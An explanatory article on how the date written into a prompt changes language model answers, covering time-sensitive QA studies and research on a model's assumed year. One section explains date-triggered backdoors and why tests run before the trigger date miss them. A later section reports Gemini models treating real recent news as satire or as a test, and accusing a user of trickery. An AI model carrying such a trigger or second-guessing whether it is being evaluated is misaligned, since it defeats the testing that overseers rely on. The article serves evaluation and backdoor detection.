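# Date effects in language models: legitimate use of the date and trigger-like sensitivity to it

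## Why a language model's behaviour may depend on the date

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it replies to a user's message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. That text often includes the current date, even if the user didn't type it, and a different date can lead to a different reply. This matters to people who evaluate models, because they may unknowingly send a different prompt when they repeat a test a week later. It also matters to people who look for hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model.

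In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, a multiple-choice algebra question that asked for all the zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂. Z₂ is an arithmetic with only two numbers, 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0, so x = 1 is the only zero. When the prompt carried the date 10 February 2025, the model calculated 1² + 1 as 2, treated 2 as different from 0, and chose the answer that there are no zeros. When the date was changed to 12 February 2025 and the prompt was otherwise identical, the model calculated 1² + 1 as 0 and chose the correct answer.

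Zahran and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and repeated runs with the same date on their fixed set-up gave byte-for-byte identical output. The change of date therefore caused the change of answer, but why it did so is much less clear. The arithmetic of Z₂ was the same on both days. Perhaps any small edit to the prompt could have changed the answer. Perhaps somebody trained the model to fail on certain dates, though one algebra error gives little reason to think so. If the question had asked for a person's age, an evaluator might have wanted the answer to change with the date.

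### How a model comes by a date

A trained model has no clock, and its parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay the same from one day to the next. Its knowledge of the world comes from text that ends at some point. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. This cutoff is not sharp, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore distinguishes a training data cutoff, where the data ends, from a reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025.

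People use a model long after its cutoff. Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5* lists a cutoff of May 2026, a release date of 24 July 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 24 July 2027. The gap between the cutoff and the day of use was about two months at release and will be nearly fourteen months by the earliest retirement date. The model's parameters don't record how much of that time has passed.

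The usual remedy is to write the date into the *system prompt*, the instructions and context that a developer or provider places before the user's message, often without showing them to the user. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes such a prompt at the start of every conversation in the Claude apps. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that the published version lacked important parts of the text, though he relied partly on Claude's account of what it had received. A user who compares two replies may therefore be unable to compare the full prompts behind them.

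Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has a placeholder for the current date and time. For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI specifies one line for the knowledge cutoff and another for the current date; its example gives June 2024 and 28 June 2025. OpenAI puts these lines in what it calls the system message and uses a separate "developer message" for the instructions that most people call the system prompt. Both messages come before the user's message, and the definition above covers both.

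Open models often get the date from their *chat template*, which is code that developers ship with a model to format messages into the text it reads. Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library for running open models, provides a function that lets a template read the computer's clock. In a discussion on its site, *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user formatted a short conversation for a Llama model and found two extra lines at the top, which gave the knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and today's date as 26 July 2024. Meta's account replied that this was intentional and that the template uses the current date unless the caller overrides it. The Llama 3.1 template, however, always prints 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date, as Zahran and colleagues explain. The *stated date*, meaning the date written in the text a model receives, may therefore be years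 away from the real one.

Providers of closed models can add a date to the model's input on their own servers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-5.1 giving the current date when the user's prompt contained no date.

A model can also look the date up if its developer has connected it to a tool that returns the current time. Vibe Index's *Time MCP Server* describes one that also converts between time zones, and gives a question about "the last 5 hours" as an example of when it helps. The date enters the conversation only after the model calls the tool. Otherwise, the model may have clues such as the header of a pasted email, the newest item in a list of search results, or a user's remark that the election was last week. These clues can conflict with the date in the system prompt.

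### When the date ought to matter

The correct answer to some questions depends on the date. A person born on 3 March 2008 is 17 if the stated date is 2 March 2026 and 18 if it is 3 March 2026. An invoice dated 10 February 2026 with thirty days to pay is due on 12 March, and the number of days left changes daily. "Last year" means 2024 in a request written on 31 December 2025 and 2025 in one written the next day, so a request for last year's inflation figure has a different correct answer on each day.

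Rules come into force and lapse, as in an example from Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A model given this account and asked "Do export controls currently block Fable 5?" should answer yes if the stated date is 20 June and no if it is 5 July.

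The date also affects how far a model should trust its own knowledge. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would if talking to somebody from the current date. If asked who holds an office, for example, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date and suggest web search. On most subjects, the warning should be light if the stated date is a week after the cutoff and heavier if it is a year after. Willison recounts that Anthropic had to state in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

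A model needs to know both the date and its knowledge cutoff to work out how out of date its knowledge is. In an OpenAI forum thread about an older model, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf said the company added a sentence with the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's prompts because the model made more mistakes about the past year without it. The added cutoff can be wrong. In another thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users complained that GPT-5.4 reported a cutoff of June 2024 and would not confirm later facts, even though one of them could get news from it up to June 2025 without a web search. If they are right, the model's caution was reasonable given the incorrect cutoff in its prompt.

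### Three explanations for a changed answer

*Date reasoning* is a change in behaviour that follows from what the stated date implies for the task. The age, the export controls and the warning about stale knowledge are all examples. A model that miscounts the days to a deadline is still reasoning from the date, even though it reasons badly, so the evaluator should mark the answer wrong without looking for a hidden cause.

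*Incidental sensitivity* is a change in behaviour that comes from the altered text in the prompt and owes nothing to what the date implies. It is possible because of the way a model writes. Let d be the stated date, q the question and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the answer. At step t the model computes a probability for each candidate token,

p(yₜ | d, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and under greedy decoding it takes the most probable one. The date stands among the conditions at every step, whether or not it is relevant. Usually one candidate is far ahead and a slight shift in the probabilities makes no difference. Now suppose that two candidates stand at 0.41 and 0.40. A different digit in the date may be enough to reverse their order, and the token that wins becomes part of the text on which all later tokens depend. In the Z₂ example, once the model had treated 1² + 1 as something other than zero, "no zeros"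 was the natural way to finish.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues hypothesise that models are so easily affected because developers may keep the system prompt fixed during the later stages of training, when models learn to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A model trained with a single wording could then be overly sensitive to any change in it, including a new date.

The remaining explanation is a trained trigger. A *backdoor* is behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. One way to create a backdoor is to train the model on a mix of examples, with bad responses when the cue is present and ordinary responses when it is absent. The model then passes ordinary tests because they lack the cue. The cue can be a phrase or a date, and researchers have deliberately built models that misbehave when the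 prompt indicates a certain year. Such a model may recognise the date as a date, but its behaviour differs from date reasoning because the task gives no reason for the behaviour and training has tied it to the cue.

Some proposed date effects fall outside these categories. One claim is that a chatbot writes shorter answers in December because it imitates people who slow down before the holidays. If so, the meaning of the date would affect tasks to which it is irrelevant, even though nobody had planted a trigger. A single model can also show several effects at once, and a backdoored model may well be as sensitive to stray edits as a model without a backdoor.

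### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If an evaluator mistakes incidental date sensitivity for a backdoor, the developer may withhold or retrain a sound model, and investigators may spend weeks looking for a trigger that does not exist. A public accusation of sabotage is also hard to retract. Legitimate reasoning about the date can raise the same suspicion. A model that becomes more cautious about saying who holds office as the stated date moves away from its training cutoff is doing what Anthropic asks of Opus 5, and training this behaviour away would make the model worse.

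An evaluator can also easily mistake a real backdoor for noise, because a model that reacts to irrelevant edits may have a trigger as well. A date is a convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't have to get it into the prompt, as they would with a secret phrase. When that date arrives, the chat template or the provider supplies it to every copy of the model that receives the current date. Any tests run under the real date before then would miss the backdoor.

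Which mistake is worse depends on the behaviour. A search for sabotage is justified by even thin evidence that a model inserts faults into code when given certain dates, but hardly by a few algebra answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### The stated date and the calendar day

The stated date is easy to confuse with the calendar day, which is the day the model runs. In a *date swap*, an experimenter sends the same question twice in one afternoon, once dated 10 February and once dated 12 February, and keeps everything else fixed. Any difference beyond the ordinary variation between repeated runs then comes from the date in the text. If the experimenter instead asks the question on 10 February and again on 12 February, much more than the date may have changed.

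Users of a deployed service cannot see much of this. Anthropic revises the system prompts of its apps from time to time. The Opus 5 prompts dated 30 October and 9 November 2026 list different available models and describe the safeguards on one of them differently, so the model could have received different instructions, as well as a different date, from an app user on those two days. These updates do not apply to requests made through the API, which other software uses to call the model. Sometimes a different model answers, because Anthropic redirects some queries for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 as a safety measure, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. A provider may also switch a general model name to a newer version.

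The same model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how it is run. Zahran and colleagues list batch size (how many requests the computer processes together), numerical precision and library version as factors that alter greedy outputs, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues add hardware. A worse answer in December than in November is therefore weak evidence that the date in the prompt had an effect. Swapping only the date in the prompt isolates its effect, but it cannot settle a complaint that a service got worse over the winter, because the provider may have changed the service in the meantime.

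A prompt can also contain two conflicting dates. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum post, describes a developer's test of an agent that had to choose the next suitable appointment date from search results gathered on a particular day. The test only made sense if the model treated that day as the present. In a simplified version, the developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three gave that date. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, gave 12 February and explained that a system message stated that date and took precedence. The developer had not written that message, and its date changed with the calendar.

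## Tasks whose right answer changes with the date

The appointment-booking test is an example of what researchers call a time-sensitive question, one whose correct answer depends on the date. A model that handles such a question well changes its answer when the stated date crosses the day the fact changed, and not otherwise. Current models do this inconsistently, and their success depends a good deal on where the date appears in the prompt.

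### How researchers build and score such a question

Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, use the question "Which team does Jordan Harris (ice hockey) play for?" Harris was with the Montreal Canadiens in December 2022, joined the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024, and joined the Boston Bruins in July 2025. The correct answer is therefore the Canadiens if the stated date is 15 December 2022, the Blue Jackets if it is 1 September 2024, and the Bruins if it is 16 July 2025.

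In general, a time-sensitive question has answers a₁, a₂, … with starting dates s₁, s₂, …, and a stated date d selects the answer aᵢ for which

sᵢ ≤ d < sᵢ₊₁.

1 March 2025 falls in the same interval as 1 September 2024, so the answer should be the same on both dates. A test also needs several dates because a model that always answered "Bruins" would get full marks on one dated only 16 July 2025, without using the date.

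The intervals usually come from databases. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) sorts recorded claims about a subject by start date and keeps those that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It leaves out players who return to a former club, because an outdated answer would then look current. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) also asks for the month and year when the answer became true, and scores that date separately. Words such as "current" need a reference date. The prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes a year and an instruction to read "now", "latest" and similar words as referring to it.

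Storing the outdated answer as well as the correct one helps researchers interpret errors. A model that answers "Blue Jackets" for July 2025 has applied information about Harris's career to the wrong time, whereas "Toronto Maple Leafs" suggests that the model lacks the information. Researchers can also vary the evidence they provide. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) compares the medical advice a model gives from memory with its advice after seeing an earlier guideline and after seeing evidence from the updated one.

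### Models that know about a change and don't apply it

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, mostly by merging them. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old communes belong to. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. When the question mentioned the reorganisation, twenty models gave the new province at least half the time, which was the researchers' threshold for counting a model as knowing the reform.

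When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" with a month and year after the reform raised that rate to 100% for six of the 20. A model has to assume a date when the question doesn't give one, so an outdated answer is perhaps understandable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines this assumption.

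An old answer is harder to excuse when the prompt contains today's date. Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt, where deployed assistants usually get it, and asked 80 questions that didn't mention the old province. When the models answered without reasoning first, 10 of 12 still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Putting "as of" and the date in the question worked better for all eight models compared, though the gain for Tencent's HY4 was within the margin of error. For GPT-6, the share of old answers fell by 74 percentage points (95% interval 66 to 83). With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

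Supplying the date through a tool helped little. With reasoning off, 69–99% of answers still gave only the old province after the model received the tool's result. When the researchers offered a date tool but didn't tell the models to use it, five of the six models never called it.

Some of these answers may come from a reasonable reading of the question, because an address that names an abolished district belongs to the old map. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 fit this explanation, since they mostly gave the new province first when the question used a commune's new name and followed the old map for an old address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 often gave the old province even for new names. Fable 5.1 often gave the old province and then explained the change, and a program that checks only the first province named would mark such an answer as outdated.

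There are also clear cases of a model using the date. When the question included the old province, Opus 5.5 gave only that province in 6% of its answers under a plain system prompt and in at least 80% when the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025. Those later answers were correct for that day, which was before the reform. Meta's Muse-Glimmer, which gets the date from its chat template, gave only the new province in 55% of its answers with the template's usual text and in 9% after the researchers removed the block containing the date and the knowledge cutoff.

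Phan and Nguyen planned the comparison of date positions only after seeing earlier results, and ran each condition once. When some conditions were repeated, the totals varied by up to 10 points, so small differences between models mean little, but a fall of 74 points is much larger than that variation.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a similar pattern in four open models with no instruction training, using questions about who holds a public position. It isolates cases in which a model can produce the newer name but gives the older one. Adding a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these cases, so those errors were not due to missing knowledge.

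### Legal questions and the date of the events

In law, the right answer often depends on the date when something happened, and today's date may be irrelevant. For example, a German tenant could validly object to a notice of termination by email on 20 February 2025, but not two months earlier, because the law required a signed letter until 1 January 2025. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 such questions, which another model had drafted and legal experts had checked.

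On amendments made after its knowledge cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome from memory in 40% of cases and gave fully correct reasoning in none. Since many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, 40% is no better than guessing. On questions governed by an older version of a law, the newer ChatGPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 35%. These scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if they had too little information, but in this condition they received none. Opus 4.5 refused to answer 25 of 113 questions.

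Prior and colleagues then had a program find the date in each question and give the model only the provisions in force on that date. ChatGPT-5.2's score rose to 73% and Opus 4.5's to about 80%. Ordinary web search was less reliable and worked worse for older cases than for recent ones.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found that models had a strong bias toward the newer law in China, where a Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. They gave nine models the facts of real court cases and asked which provisions applied and in which version. The score is the number of correct provision-and-version pairs divided by the number of pairs chosen by the model, the court or both. All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. Yet they correctly identified which version a given provision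 came from at least 88% of the time. A hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416 at its high reasoning setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 0.131 with the same hint.

Models recognise the correct version of a law more reliably than they recall it. In *LexKairos* (2026), by Li, Feng and colleagues, the best of eight models, Gemini-3-Flash with thinking on, correctly named the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date 61% of the time. It scored 93% when it only had to confirm whether a given version was in force.

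The Chinese and Vietnamese results are opposite, so models do not consistently favour either old or new facts. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may favour the old map because so much text describes it. The same guess would fit the Chinese cases, because people had been writing about the Civil Code for several years.

### Dates that pull a model towards the wrong document

A prompt may contain several dates, and some of them should not affect the answer. For example, software that fetches a web page may record a collection date, the day it made the copy, but fetching an old page today does not make its contents newer. Oh and colleagues tested whether models understand this by giving them two versions of the same Wikipedia page.

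In the Harris example, the version from 30 August 2024 lists the Blue Jackets and the version from 8 July 2025 lists the Bruins. The question is about 16 July 2025, so the answer is the Bruins. The researchers labelled one version as collected on 16 July and the other as collected on 17 July, then swapped the labels. They kept the question, both texts and the revision dates the same, and explained in the prompt what each kind of date meant. They did this for 595 pages with five open models, showing the versions in both orders.

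Accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 points lower when the older version had the question's date. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the older answer, which became 37.6 to 49.8 points more common. Accuracy also fell by 38.3 to 53.1 points on 128 other pages.

In this swap, the label that matched the question's date was also the earlier one, so a model might have preferred the copy with the earlier label. Oh and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the question's date and the day before it as labels, on the 497 pages where the revision dates allowed this. They also tried labels one day and seven days after the question's date, so that neither matched it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the older version received the matching or closer date, with 95% intervals in brackets.

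| Model | Question's date and next day (497 pages) | Question's date and previous day (497 pages) | One and seven days later (595 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40.4 [−50.6, −30.1] | −39.0 [−48.2, −29.5] | +1.2 [−0.5, +2.8] |
| Phi-4 | −46.9 [−61.5, −31.6] | −29.0 [−38.4, −19.1] | −30.8 [−43.0, −19.2] |
| Mistral-24B | −52.0 [−63.8, −40.3] | −39.6 [−51.6, −27.7] | −31.6 [−36.8, −26.2] |
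| Qwen3.5-35B | −38.5 [−45.7, −31.4] | −34.3 [−42.6, −26.0] | −28.2 [−35.1, −21.5] |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −49.6 [−61.9, −36.9] | −32.2 [−40.8, −23.6] | −38.9 [−48.1, −28.7] |

A preference for the earliest copy cannot explain the losses in the middle column. Four of the models reacted to a close date as well as an exact match, but Qwen2.5-7B reacted only to an exact match. Swapping the two labels had little effect when both were months after the question's date.

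The models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points when told not to choose between versions by collection date. They lost 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question's date was written with the name of the month, so that it no longer looked identical to the label. When the questions involved invented people and organisations, about which the models could remember nothing, they lost more than 92 points.

Stronger models did much better. On the 128 pages, the swap changed GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by −1.2 points (−4.8 to +1.5) and Claude Fable 5.1's by −0.4 (−1.9 to +0.9) at high reasoning effort. Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points on the invented records at low effort, but nearly all of its answers still contained the correct name, often with extra text that the strict scoring rejected. Reasoning may explain part of the advantage, since turning it on reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nvidia's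 Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8 points even with reasoning on.

Oh and colleagues also relabelled the dates as administrative and told the models that they were unrelated to how fresh or valid the text was. They used a different comparison for this test, in which the newer version always carried the question's date and the older version carried either that date or an earlier one. Accuracy on the later question was 7.6 to 25.4 points lower when both versions carried the question's date than when the older version carried an earlier one. After the relabelling, the loss was still 5.5 to 25.4 points, so calling the dates irrelevant did not remove their influence.

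This result is hard to classify as either legitimate use of the date or trigger-like sensitivity to it. A document dated close to the day in question is often the best one to trust, and a model that follows this rule will usually appear to reason well about time. In these tests, the models followed the rule despite a statement in the prompt that it did not apply. Their behaviour does not count as date reasoning, because nothing in the task justified the change. It also differs from the algebra answer that flipped between two days in February, because the models moved consistently towards one document and responded to how close the dates were. Answers that change sensibly with the date are therefore not enough to show that a model understands what the date means, and a better test includes a date that points to the wrong answer.

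### Ignoring a date and overreacting to one

A wrong answer to a time-sensitive question does not show which mistake the model made. A model that answers "Blue Jackets" to a question about July 2025 may have ignored the question's date, or it may have followed a misleading date on an old document. The model should give the date more weight in the first case and give some dates less weight in the second.

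Phan and Nguyen also asked about communes whose province had not changed, which let them detect overreaction. A date after the reform should not affect those answers, and it had almost no effect on GPT-6 and several Claude models. But Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost 18 to 21 points because they wrongly placed some of these communes in a neighbouring province, even though the date helped them update facts that had changed.

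A test in which the date never matters can't detect the opposite mistake, which is ignoring the date when it does matter. A model that ignored every date would be perfectly stable on the eight standard datasets in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no time-dependent questions, but it would still wrongly name Columbus as Harris's team for a user in July 2025.

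## What year a model takes it to be

If a question doesn't include a date, a model's answer depends on the year its training has led it to assume. That year can still affect its output after someone supplies a date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford measured the assumed year both by the verbs a model puts after a year and by the year it gives when asked. The two measures usually agree in a newly trained model, but a date in the prompt changes the year it gives much more easily than it changes the verbs.

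### Verb tense and direct questions

People write "In 1960 there was" and "In 2050 there will be", so a model trained on their writing learns which verbs tend to follow which years. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of five possible next words. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future, because English also uses the present tense for planned events. The *associative current year* is the first year y for which

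p(was or were | In y there) < p(is, are or will | In y there).

The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked directly. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and a request for a story that begins with the current year, then averaged the replies and rounded to the nearest year.

They measured the associative year in 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It matched the training cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. The average error was 0.85 years. An older method, which looks for the period whose text a model predicts best, had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense method's average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and gave January 2029 for a model whose data ended in December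 2023.

The associative year seems to come from the statistics of the training text. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, a family of open models, on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one. Between the two stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model (about one billion parameters) and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2019 there was" in samples of both collections. The same definition applied to these counts gave 2020 for the web collection and 2024 for the selective one.

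The tense measure is accurate only when the year appears as a number, so it does not measure a model's general sense of what has already happened. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense even for events years after their data ended. The base models also did badly at naming the latest holders of titles such as Olympic host or Nobel laureate. They gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%.

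The declarative year forms later, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model trains on examples of instructions and good responses. Before this stage, OLMo2-1B answered the ten prompts with very different years, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. To find out whether the instructions or the years were responsible, the researchers fine-tuned the base model again on altered versions of the data. When they removed every example containing a year, the model consistently gave 2021. When they shifted all the years by a fixed amount, from 35 years earlier to 200 years later, the declarative year moved by the same amount, give or take a year. Fine-tuning on instructions therefore makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine what the answer is.

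### Tracing the two years inside a model

Two measures can give the same year while relying on different processes inside the model. To look for the process behind verb tense, van Adrichem and colleagues intervened on the internal representations of OLMo2-7B. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with different years, such as "In 1900, there" and "In 2100, there". They then copied one component of the second prompt's numbers into the run on the first prompt and checked whether the verb changed to suit the second year.

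They used a search procedure to find the component, a single weighted combination of the numbers. Copying it at the last token of the year controlled the verb's tense from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers. Copying a random component produced the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway. In several early layers, copying the original component also worked more than 90% of the time with numbers from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is". This effect faded in later layers, which suggests that the model first detects a number that looks like a year and only later uses its context.

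For the declarative year, the researchers used a cruder method: they set the output of one kind of component to zero over five consecutive layers, at one token at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the first three digits of its answer. They tested the questions "What is the current year?" and "What is the date today?" and the unfinished lines "Current year:" and "Date today:". The tokens and layers with the largest effect differed between these four prompts. Often the first token had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. When the researchers applied the same method to verb tense, the largest effect was consistently at the year itself in early layers and at the final token in later ones.

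The researchers conclude that the two years depend on different causal pathways. But the comparison is a little uneven, because the tense experiments mostly used one sentence frame while the declarative ones varied the wording and format. Even putting the tense prompt in capital letters made the copying less reliable, and it succeeded in at most 74% of pairs. The researchers also ran both sets of interventions on a single model.

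### Giving the model a different year

The most practical way to change a model's year is to state another one in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the sentence "The current year is [target year]" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They first fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with a sentence of this kind that always gave 2023, to prepare it for prompts that state a year. Its declarative year then matched the target exactly in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year did so in only 1.7%. For a version without this preparation, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. In both versions the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030. When the system prompt gave the year as 2223, both versions gave 2223 as the current year, but their verbs changed tense at 2023.

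The researchers repeated the test on other models with no special training. The table gives the percentage of target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
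| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

No model matched the associative year in much more than half of the cases, and model size did not predict either score well. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.3%, the same as a model whose associative year never changed, which would match one target in 351. Two of the smaller models were exceptions to the gap between the two measures and did better on verb tense than on the direct question, one slightly and one considerably. The scoring is strict, since a model that was always one year off would score zero.

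Changing the model's parameters did not reliably move both the declarative and the associative year to the target. The researchers fine-tuned eight OLMo2-1B models on shifted years. The associative year matched the target in one of them (2029) and came within three years of it in two more (2017 and 2041). For 2058 it reached 2050, but for 1988 and 2223 it stayed at 2020 and 2022. They also tried weight editing, which alters a small part of a model's parameters to change a particular association. An edit to the statement "The current year is" gave the right declarative year for all eight targets but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. An edit to the links between years and tenses brought the associative year within six years of every target, and exactly onto five of them, but left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023.

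A single crossover year could hide a gradual change in the verbs, so the researchers also scored every year from 1900 to 2250. They averaged −log p over these years, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct tense (past before the target year, present or future from then on). A perfect score is 0. The edits to year and tense scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the system prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.96. The system prompts therefore failed on verb tense across the range as well as on the crossover year.

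### What a date swap can miss

If an evaluator changes the stated date from 2024 to 2026 and a model's answers stay the same, the task may have given the model no reason to use the date, or the answers may depend on associations from training that the new date did not change. Asking the model what year it is cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a correct reply shows only that the declarative year (the year the model states) has changed.

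A partial effect is just as hard to interpret. A model might give the year as 2026 but still write about events in 2025 as if they were still to come. An evaluator who saw the date change some answers but not others might suspect a trigger that works only on certain prompts, when the model had learned these two habits separately and the date had changed only one of them.

Almost all of the study's 351 target years are far from any date an evaluator would normally use, and the associative year did move a little within its narrow range, matching exactly when the system prompt gave 2029. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often a swap between 2024 and 2026 would succeed. The researchers also didn't test whether the associative year influences other behaviour, such as which province or office-holder a model names. The Vietnamese results, in which models often gave outdated provinces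 despite a date in the system prompt, would fit such an influence but don't establish it.

### Deployed models that dispute the date

A model can also read the stated date correctly and treat it as false. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model rejected his attempts to prove that the year was 2025. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could search. Some doubt was understandable while it had only Karpathy's word and the evidence he supplied, but it was not sensible to accuse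 him of trickery over an ordinary date.

Two months earlier, Simon Willison had asked Nano Banana, another Google model, for the main world events of December 2024. As van Adrichem and colleagues record, it replied that this date was in the future, although its documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025. A recent cutoff evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will assume a recent year. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that the declarative year follows the fine-tuning examples, which may be older than the newest pre-training text. This could explain Nano Banana's reply, but nobody outside Google can easily check.

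Jeff Kaufman found the same kind of doubt in Gemini 3.0 Pro even when it had both a stated date and search results. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (12 February 2026), he describes asking it who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its visible reasoning it had described news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". While reasoning about another question, it treated the stated date as further evidence that the situation was a test. Kaufman says that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after using a lot of time and tokens on imagined scenarios. An evaluator who recorded only final answers would therefore miss most of this doubt.

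A model's assumption about the year can also affect how it handles a task. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events. According to the reasoning shown to the writer, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". Google shows users a summary of the reasoning, which may not be a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

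Users of Google's developer forum had reported similar trouble with earlier models. One contributor to *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* wrote that Gemini 2 models either said 2025 was in the future or treated anything newer than their knowledge as a mistake. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user put "Today is Tue Apr 15, 2025" in the system instructions, but the model still gave a different date when asked for today's. Another user replied that, with the date also in the system instructions, Gemini 2.5 correctly handled a question about an experiment that began on 1 April and needed 20 days. If both reports are accurate, a model can use a stated date in a calculation but fail to repeat it on request, which is another reason not to rely only on asking it directly.

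These are individual reports, nearly all about one company's models, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. The users may also have been unaware of other text in the prompt. The reports do show that a model can have a legible date in its prompt without assuming that it is the current date.

### Asking a model to forget what came later

Some researchers want a model to respond as if it were an earlier year. For example, a test of how well it forecasts events from 2019 is unfair if its training data includes what happened. Researchers can instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date, which is called a *prompted knowledge cutoff*. This is a stronger request than stating a date, which tells the model when the present is but doesn't tell it to disregard later information.

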